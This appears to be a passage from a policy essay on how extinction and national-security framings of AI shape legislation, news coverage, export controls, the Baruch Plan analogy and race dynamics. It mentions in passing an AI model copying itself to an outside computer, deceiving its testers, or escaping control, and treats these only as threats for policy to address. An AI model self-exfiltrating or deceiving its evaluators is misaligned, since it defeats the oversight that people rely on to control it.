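The surge of attention in September 2026 supports Soares on one point, because it followed a blunt extinction warning less than a year after the message test had ranked extinction last. But people who read a post don't necessarily sign a petition or call a representative, the kinds of action Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to encourage. Their own explanation may also account for the change, since the summer's attacks by AI agents had made the danger less abstract than it had been the previous October.

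### What legislators and journalists actually cover

Existential risks made up a small share of news coverage of AI harms up to late 2024, which is evidence against the idea that they were crowding out other harms there. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of them. Economic risks, including job losses, appeared in about 25%, privacy in 13.6%, and discrimination and bias in 13.0%. Environmental damage received less coverage than existential risks, appearing in 1.9%.

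The researchers used an AI model to sort the articles, and it put about 15% of the 1,060 items checked in clearly wrong categories. Errors at that rate could noticeably change the figure for existential risk, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 7% and 25%. The sample also includes the months after the 2023 extinction statement, when the subject was more prominent than it had ever been.

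US federal policy shows a more complicated pattern. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI, including proposed and adopted measures, from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. They used an AI model to record which risks each document mentioned and whether it described specific measures against them. The table gives some of the results.

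| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Competitive pressure to release unsafe AI | 251 | 36.7% | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 19.0% | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
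| AI pursuing its own goals against human interests | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 |

Most extinction warnings centre on AI that pursues its own goals, a risk mentioned in fewer than half as many documents as discrimination. But some also concern AI that could help people build weapons, which falls under dangerous capabilities. Together, these two categories get more mentions than discrimination. Critics and defenders of extinction warnings could both cite this table, depending on how broadly they define extinction risk.

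Labour is arguably the most neglected area, with detailed measures in only seven documents. Talk of extinction is unlikely to be the cause, since AI pursuing its own goals got hardly more attention. National security is more likely to have crowded labour out, because 415 of the documents deal with that sector. Another explanation, from Hung and colleagues, is that harms such as inequality involve disputes over values and no person or agency is obviously responsible for them.

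State lawmakers give more attention to present harms than to AI safety or frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025) sorted by theme 210 bills that would affect industry. High-risk systems and automated decisions made up 11.7%, employment 9.6% and health 8.8%, compared with 5.4% for AI safety and 2.9% for frontier or foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that extinction warnings are mostly about. The same organisation's *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026) lists two laws on frontier models from 2025 and five on chatbots.

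The pattern continued in 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July. Lawmakers in 34 states introduced close to 100 bills on chatbots, far more than on any other AI subject, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) describes legislators moving from general AI laws to separate bills on particular harms, in areas such as health care and employment.

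Interest in AI's benefits may do more than talk of extinction to draw state legislators' attention away from other AI harms. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state committees on AI, found that the committees discussed risks in far less depth than benefits. The risks they raised included privacy, misuse, overreliance and job losses.

### Why counts cannot settle it

Counting bills gives a minor amendment the same weight as a landmark law. SB 1047 counts as one bill, but it occupied California's legislature for months. Hearings and staff time would be a better measure, and these counts include neither. The counts also ended before the September warning. Since then, the most prominent federal proposals have dealt with the most advanced models, so legislative time may have begun to shift toward them. However, none of December's main bills would override stronger state laws.

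Defenders of the warnings often reply that attention is not fixed. The fullest version is by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the authors set out the opposing argument fairly. As they reconstruct it, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
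2. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation.
3. It lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to concentrate on future AI in their legislative proposals.

The next step in the argument is that if talk of extinction has these four effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues dispute both steps. They doubt that such talk causes the effects, and they deny that the effects would necessarily distract from present harm, because concern about one danger can increase concern about others.

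Among politicians, they cite California governor Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed SB 1047, partly because it overlooked the risks of smaller models. They also cite the breadth of Biden's executive order. These are good examples of politicians who dealt with both kinds of risk. However, the veto is weaker evidence than it looks, because legislators had already spent their time on the bill when Newsom rejected it.

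Swoboda and colleagues also point out that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown alongside concern about extinction. Attention to present harms has therefore not collapsed, but it might have grown faster without the warnings about extinction. Testing this would require a comparison, for example between similar legislatures that heard the warnings at different times.

They concede that some trade-offs are real. A developer worried about bias might pay to remove prejudiced material from a model's training data, while one worried about extinction might consider this useless. Governments make such choices too. The clearest case is the British government's decision that its renamed AI Security Institute would not work on bias, although ministers cited security and crime more than extinction as the reason.

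### Do the companies gain?

Extinction warnings and sales pitches for AI both assume that it will be immensely powerful. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that companies have made AGI's expected effect on society central to their case for investment. But investors could have learned how capable AI was by using it. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and Swoboda and colleagues argue that ChatGPT explains this growth more simply than talk of extinction does. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the warnings.

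AI company executives have unusual access to governments, and three of them met Sunak before the extinction statement came out. But tobacco and energy executives also had great influence while playing down the dangers of their products, so wealth alone may explain this access.

The AI industry has not used extinction warnings consistently. Nick Clegg, when he was Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. A company that wants to avoid rules on its most advanced models can therefore also benefit from the argument that talk of extinction distracts from current harms.

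The evidence is mixed on whether talk of catastrophe is a strategy for avoiding regulation. SB 1047 grew out of fear of catastrophe, yet it would have made companies legally liable for harm. OpenAI opposed earlier state bills on frontier models, but in 2026 it endorsed an Illinois bill that requires outside audits from 2028. It described the bill as a way for a few large states to set a standard for the whole country. OpenAI may have given in to pressure, or it may have preferred one acceptable standard to many different ones.

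The events of September 2026 are just as hard to interpret, because the warning came before both a proposed ban on superintelligence, which no company developing it would choose, and a friendly White House agreement with the industry. Comparing companies that endorsed extinction warnings with companies that dismissed them, as Meta did, would be more informative. If the warnings are a successful lobbying strategy, the companies that endorsed them should have had more meetings with ministers or faced milder rules than the others.

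## Which policies a security framing opens and which it closes

Once legislators agree that the government should act on AI, the way speakers have described the danger affects which policies seem reasonable. A government that fears a rival country will readily restrict exports and keep secrets, but it will resist anything that slows its own companies. If it fears for humanity, it has a reason to slow those companies, but it usually needs the rival to slow down too. If it sees AI as a risk to manage, it can rely on inspections and lawsuits, which may work too slowly to prevent a sudden catastrophe.

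### Eight instruments under three framings

The table shows how each framing tends to affect eight policies.

| Instrument | Threat to the nation | Threat to humanity | Manageable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Easier | Easier if they limit everyone's computing power, harder if they favour one side | Harder, except for specific dangerous goods |
| Secrecy | Easier | Mixed: it hides dangerous knowledge but obstructs inspection | Harder, because auditors need information |
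| State-led development | Easier | Harder, unless rivals share the project | Little effect |
| Licensing | Mixed: it keeps models from enemies but costs time | Easier | Easier if the burden matches the risk |
| A pause | Harder | Easier | Harder |
| A treaty | Harder with the rival, easier with allies | Easier to propose, still hard to agree | Easier for technical standards |
| Product rules | Harder | Little effect | Easier |
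| Civil rights remedies | Harder | Little effect | Easier |

Licensing, which requires a developer to get approval before building or releasing a model, is the hardest policy to classify as opened or closed by a security framing. According to Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), China's draft rules on generative AI required advance licences in all cases. The final version, in July 2023, dropped that requirement but kept security assessments and strict content controls. Abiri connects the change to Chinese leaders' view of AI as a contest between great powers, but admits that the evidence is circumstantial because the leaders do not publish their deliberations. They may simply have wanted to help a weak economy.

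Officials are most likely to adopt product rules when they treat AI as a manageable risk. In the European Union, a "high risk" label triggers legal duties, and Guo and Zhang found that terms for certification procedures were among the most influential in the EU's policy texts. European officials could extend procedures they already used for other products. A government without such procedures might respond differently to the same warning.

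Civil rights remedies let people challenge a decision that an AI system makes about them, such as rejecting their job application. A national security framing works against these remedies because they impose duties on domestic companies without weakening a foreign enemy. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. The order described a race with adversaries for supremacy and criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.

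### When protecting one country protects others

Treating AI as a threat to one nation can help or hinder efforts to treat it as a threat to humanity. Buzan and Wæver distinguished two kinds of link between the national and global levels in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells have applied the distinction to AI. The link is positive when states agree on what the threat is and what it endangers, and negative when they see each other as the threat.

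Biological weapons are a clear case where a security framing helps. A government afraid that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology and DNA suppliers to screen orders. It would be acting to protect its own citizens, but epidemics cross borders, so other countries would be safer too. Their governments would have the same motive to act.

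Protecting model weights from theft is a less clear-cut example. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can often remove its safeguards. Suppose the US government orders AI companies to guard their weights against Chinese spies. The two governments do not agree on the threat, and the US does not want to help China, its rival, but the order would still make everyone else safer. The encryption and staff checks that stop a Chinese spy would also stop a criminal gang, and might stop a model from copying itself to an outside computer. Fewer groups would obtain a dangerous system, and some of those stopped might have used it against China.

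The details could reverse this. If officials classified the models to protect them, independent auditors and foreign scientists might lose access. China might also conclude that the United States was preparing to use a decisive advantage, and speed up its own work.

### The arithmetic of a race

Racing a rival is the negative case. Suppose a government could spend six months testing its most advanced AI system before developing it further. Its advisers think testing would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone from 10% to 2%, but would raise the chance that the rival wins the race from 20% to 60%. The right choice depends on how bad the rival's victory would be compared with extinction. Call this *w*, where 0 means harmless and 1 means just as bad. The expected losses, in points out of 100, are roughly:

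- without testing: 10 + 20*w*
- with testing: 2 + 60*w*

If officials think the rival's victory would be a tenth as bad as extinction, testing is better, with a loss of 8 against 12. If they think it would be equally bad, testing is worse, with a loss of 62 against 30. The choice changes when *w* reaches 0.2. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the danger from the rival's own untested system, which would make testing alone even less worthwhile. But they show how calling the race a matter of national survival can make skipping the tests the rational choice, even though the estimated danger from AI stays the same.

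If both governments tested for the same six months, neither would fall behind. The loss would be 2 + 20*w*, which is lower at every value of *w* than the loss without testing. Each would still be tempted to cheat, so the agreement would depend on inspection. This is why Aschenbrenner and Deogin's dispute over whether rivals could verify a treaty matters.

A race also creates an incentive for a first strike, as Aschenbrenner conceded. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think such a strike could target the leading country's data centres.

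### The failure to control the atomic bomb

The political scientist Nathan Sears, whose thesis Deogin used against Aschenbrenner, asked why states so often fail to take extraordinary action to protect humanity. A memorial post, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reproduces the thesis abstract. No world authority can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Sears identified three influences on them: how stable the balance of power is, which groups at home can persuade the government, and what leaders personally believe about the threat. Attempts at extraordinary action fail when the powers fear each other more than the common danger.

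The best-known failure is the plan to control atomic energy that the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to a United Nations commission in June 1946. He framed it as a choice "between the quick and the dead". An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic production, from the uranium mines onwards, and would inspect all countries. No government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

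The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with the bombs destroyed before controls were agreed. Baruch's plan would have required it to open its territory to inspectors while only the Americans had the weapon, while the Soviet plan would have required the Americans to disarm with no assurance that anyone else would stay unarmed. Ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan in December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

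All three of Sears's conditions were unfavourable. The American monopoly was certain to be temporary. Scientists who wanted international control had to compete with generals and members of Congress who wanted to keep the secret. As for the leaders, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of research that builds on Sears, describes Truman as "only half persuaded" of international control and says that Stalin seems never to have considered it.

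In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which gave the US government a monopoly over the materials for bombs and made information about them secret, even from the British scientists who had helped build the first ones. Fear of the bomb therefore led to secrecy and state control at home, while the treaty failed. People who warn that AI threatens humanity could see their warnings used to justify similar national measures.

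The article on lock-in notes that when the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. By the time most accepted that it did, governments had built their defences around it, and it had become hard to give up. Deterrence also seems to make major wars rarer, so each generation can benefit from it and leave most of the risk to later ones. Advanced AI could become similarly hard to restrict if companies and armies come to depend on it.

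*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) finds that no attempt to securitize nuclear weapons or climate change on behalf of humanity has succeeded. It criticizes scholars for neglecting failed attempts and explaining them case by case, so the general pattern is better established than any one reason for it. States have still agreed on many limited nuclear measures, such as test bans and inspections, so the failure of the most ambitious plan did not rule out every treaty.

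### Why biological weapons were different

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, shows that rival great powers can agree to ban a class of weapons. President Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought the weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons, and feared that weaker states could copy them cheaply. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use the case to argue that national securitization can be a step towards protecting humanity, because states gave up their programmes for selfish reasons and negotiated afterwards.

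But the convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The convention is therefore good evidence that governments can agree on a ban, but not that they will obey it.

The comparison also offers limited encouragement for AI, because Nixon gave up a weapon that his generals hardly wanted, whereas governments expect advanced AI to bring military power and wealth. A closer parallel would be an agreement against uses of AI that no government wants, such as helping terrorists make pathogens.

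### Who gains authority

Security language also affects whose opinion counts. In *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum identified three features of how people talk about cybersecurity. They drew partly on the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, which disabled the websites of banks, newspapers and government bodies. First, speakers describe a chain of disasters in which the failure of one network brings down the economy and the armed forces. Second, they connect this to everyday experience, such as a virus on a home computer. Third, speakers treat cybersecurity as a subject for technical experts, whose advice then seems politically neutral. Hansen and Nissenbaum called this "technification".

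Computer scientists gained authority because few others could judge whether a network was safe. AI researchers have a similar advantage. In September 2026 legislators took the extinction warning seriously largely because people who built the systems had confirmed it. Researchers are well placed to say whether a model can deceive its testers, but they have no special authority on how much danger a country should accept in return for new medicines, or on who should control the technology. Those questions can look technical once security experts are in charge of them.

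Technical authority has limits, since Congress built its first computer crime law around outside hackers despite experts' warnings about insiders.

Secrecy strengthens some experts at the expense of others. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) points out that security agencies can classify information and restrict who works on strategic AI programmes, which lets them control how the danger is described. An outside scientist cannot easily dispute a threat assessment based on secret evidence. Someone who claims that an AI system discriminated against them is in an even worse position, because they need to know how the system works and may be unable to find out.

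### A Manhattan Project on paper

The proposal for state-led development with the strongest official backing came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. Congress would let the government sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

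All 12 commissioners approved the report. The recommendation defined the goal as systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", but did not mention the possibility of losing control of them. The security framing clearly preceded the recommendation. Congress had created the commission in 2000 to examine the security implications of trade with China, so its members were likely to see AI as part of the US-China rivalry.

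The policy that followed was much milder. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), published in the Federal Register, is the November order in which Trump compared his new science programme to the Manhattan Project. It directed the Energy Department to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear fusion and critical materials, and to try to have its AI platform working on one of them within 270 days. It did not mention artificial general intelligence. The work was "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress had to fund it in the usual way. The leaders of the original Manhattan Project hid most of its roughly $2 billion in spending from Congress.

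The wartime comparison was therefore mostly rhetoric for a research programme that officials could have justified without it. The order does include some substantive rules on classified data and vetting users, but the department's laboratories, which also design nuclear weapons, had long followed such rules.

A larger role for the state does not always depend on fear of an enemy. In June 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Trump was open to partial government ownership of AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," Trump said, which was closer to an argument about sharing wealth than one about defence.

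Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The danger is that people choose the part of nuclear history that suits them. They can cite the Manhattan Project to support a secret race to build AI, or the Baruch Plan, proposed only a year after the first nuclear test, to support international control.

### Chip controls

Export controls are the clearest example of a strong measure that national security language made possible. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the chips used to train AI and of the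 equipment used to make them. These restrictions came before ChatGPT's release and the 2023 extinction statement, so fear for humanity did not produce them.

In this case, the security framing probably helped cause the policy as well as describe it. Sullivan stated the aim before the rules appeared, and the rules matched that aim. US law also lets the Commerce Department impose export controls without a new vote in Congress or the public consultation that most regulations require. Officials could hardly have used those powers just to help American chip companies, which stood to lose sales.

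The same framing has since supported opposite decisions. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. Opponents said the chips would strengthen a rival, while supporters said selling them would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Both sides were arguing about American advantage, so their shared concern for national security could not settle whether to allow the sales.

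The government tightened the controls again on 16 November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to use American chips by renting computing power in other countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes an interim final rule on chip sales to data centres abroad. Agencies issue such rules before considering public comments. Exporters will now need licences for Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026).

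The security framing had supplied the rule's legal powers and purpose years earlier. Security language had hardly changed since 2022, so it cannot explain why the rule came that week. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by Political Wire, called the rule "long-awaited" and linked it to the controversy surrounding Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI* (2026) makes the same connection in its headline. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that Trump was also preparing for talks with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. In Kingdon's terms, the scandal probably opened a policy window for a rule that officials had already prepared.

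Chip controls can serve humanity as a whole, because a treaty limiting the most powerful AI would need a way to track computing power. But controls aimed at China also give it a reason to make its own chips, which nobody else could track.

### New names for two institutes

Name changes are weaker evidence of what a framing does. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the new name mostly described existing work. Ministers also wanted to reassure investors as well as warn about enemies. In the title of its announcement, cited in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), the government promised to tackle AI security risks "to unleash growth".

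The change did close one option, work on bias. Security language made that exclusion easier to explain because biased software does not look like an attack.

In the United States, the change of president explains more. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, more than four months before the Commerce Department removed "safety" from its institute's name. Announcing the new name, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He then gave the institute a list of national security risks to study. Lutnick accepted security as a reason to examine foreign companies, but not as a reason to regulate American ones.

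The institute's staff still test American models for dangerous capabilities, so some of the safety work survived under the new name. A new administration hostile to "safety" might have abolished an institute that could not describe its work as security. If so, that is a point in favour of the security framing, but nobody can check what would have happened without it.

### The race as an argument against rules

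Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to win the AI race. In March 2025 OpenAI told the government that state laws could "undermine" national security, and warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models, also partly on security grounds. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style regulations.

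Companies would have opposed many of these rules anyway. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing included the argument, unrelated to advanced AI, that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Rivalry with China often gives a company a respectable reason for something it already wants. Citing it can still affect the outcome, because a legislator who would ignore a complaint about costs may hesitate to help an enemy.

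Competition with China does not always outweigh other interests in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to stay ahead of China. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Senators in both parties wanted to protect children, artists and their own states' powers.

Abiri also argues that regulation and security do not conflict. The measured performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a company that skips safety checks may gain only a brief lead. Rules that stop models from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons protect the country that adopts them. The argument is persuasive for rules on dangerous capabilities but less so for rules that slow development in general, since a lead of a few months could matter a great deal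 if AI starts to improve itself.

By October 2026 the argument was also being used against slowing AI development. Truthdig's opinion article *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) observed that treating American primacy as a security imperative lets the administration call any slowdown strategically dangerous. Trump had made much the same case against a slowdown when he dismissed the extinction warning in September.

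### Emergency powers or ordinary law?

Some people concerned about AI catastrophe want more security language. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a national security lens is the most effective way to understand AI's challenges. It proposes that governments deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to spy on and sabotage them, track AI chips to keep them from rogue groups, and make chips at home so that a foreign crisis could not cut off the supply.

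The first proposal tries to use rivalry between states as a restraint. If each state knows that the others will disable any project that threatens them, none can safely rush ahead, even without a treaty. But a government would have to detect such a project in time and disable it without starting a war. A civilian regulator could never do this, which supports the case for security agencies. The risk of war also shows how dangerous an extraordinary measure can be.

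A simpler argument for strong language is that legislators rarely impose large costs on a profitable industry to prevent a disaster that has not happened. The United States required safety testing of new drugs in 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. A country cannot learn from its own extinction, so supporters of strong measures have to persuade people beforehand.

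In *Existential security* (2023), Hobson and Corry distrust emergency powers even when the goal is to save everyone. They are responding to Sears's earlier proposal to make humanity's survival the basis of security policy. They ask who would speak for humanity, and fear that powerful states would present their own interests as everyone's. They also warn that possible future risks have no natural end, so emergency measures could become permanent. Their most extreme example is Nick Bostrom's suggestion that some technologies might require constant surveillance of the whole population to prevent misuse.

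Governments have often used security to expand their own powers, which supports the general worry, but almost all the documented abuses involve national security. Nobody has yet given a world body emergency powers over AI, and the failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that the great powers would refuse to. The more likely danger is that one state will use a warning about a threat to humanity to give its own security agencies new powers.

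Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer to manage AI through ordinary regulation, which they expect to last longer and allow more cooperation. They think government registration, monitoring and control of every AI system above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. This seems too strong for licensing within one country, since governments already approve drugs and aircraft before sale under ordinary laws, and the MONITOR Act would do something similar for advanced models. Their point holds better for a worldwide ban or pause, which would require states to give up an advantage without knowing whether rivals had done the same.

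### What widens or narrows the choice

The policies a security framing opens or closes depend most on what the speaker says would count as defeat. If the danger is theft by criminals, an engineered epidemic or a system that escapes control, a government can respond with security rules, inspections, licences or a treaty, and other governments may want the same things. If the danger is falling behind a rival, any measure that slows development adds to it, so officials can choose freely among ways to go faster, but a pause or a strict licence looks like surrender.

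Leaders can also move from one definition to another. In 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Congress that AI posed grave threats to national security, but that pausing would only hand power to adversaries. In September 2026 he said the industry must slow down. That month the extinction warning also alarmed Cruz, who had wanted to outrace China. A slowdown became possible to discuss because both men, who could still worry about China, gave more weight to a danger that a faster American programme would not remove.

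A security framing also opens policies that are useful even if the rival does nothing, such as protecting model weights and screening DNA orders. A pause by one country is not useful in this way unless its lead is long or it can verify that others have stopped. Research on verification can therefore make a treaty more realistic before any leader is willing to sign one.

Acting early helps because fewer institutions and companies depend on the technology yet. But officials who act in haste may grant powers before they understand the problem. Congress can limit the damage by setting an expiry date for those powers, allowing appeals to a court, and requiring disclosure of everything that does not need to be secret. Without such limits, powers meant to be temporary can become the normal way of governing AI.

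Finally, much depends on which institution receives the authority. In 1988 Congress ended the NSA's role in most civilian computer security, but only after members had proposed a civilian agency to replace it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary. The bills before Congress in December would instead put a regulator in the Commerce Department. Until one of them passes, Clayton coordinates federal work on AI, and officials responsible for consumers, workers and civil rights have no equivalent position from which to object.
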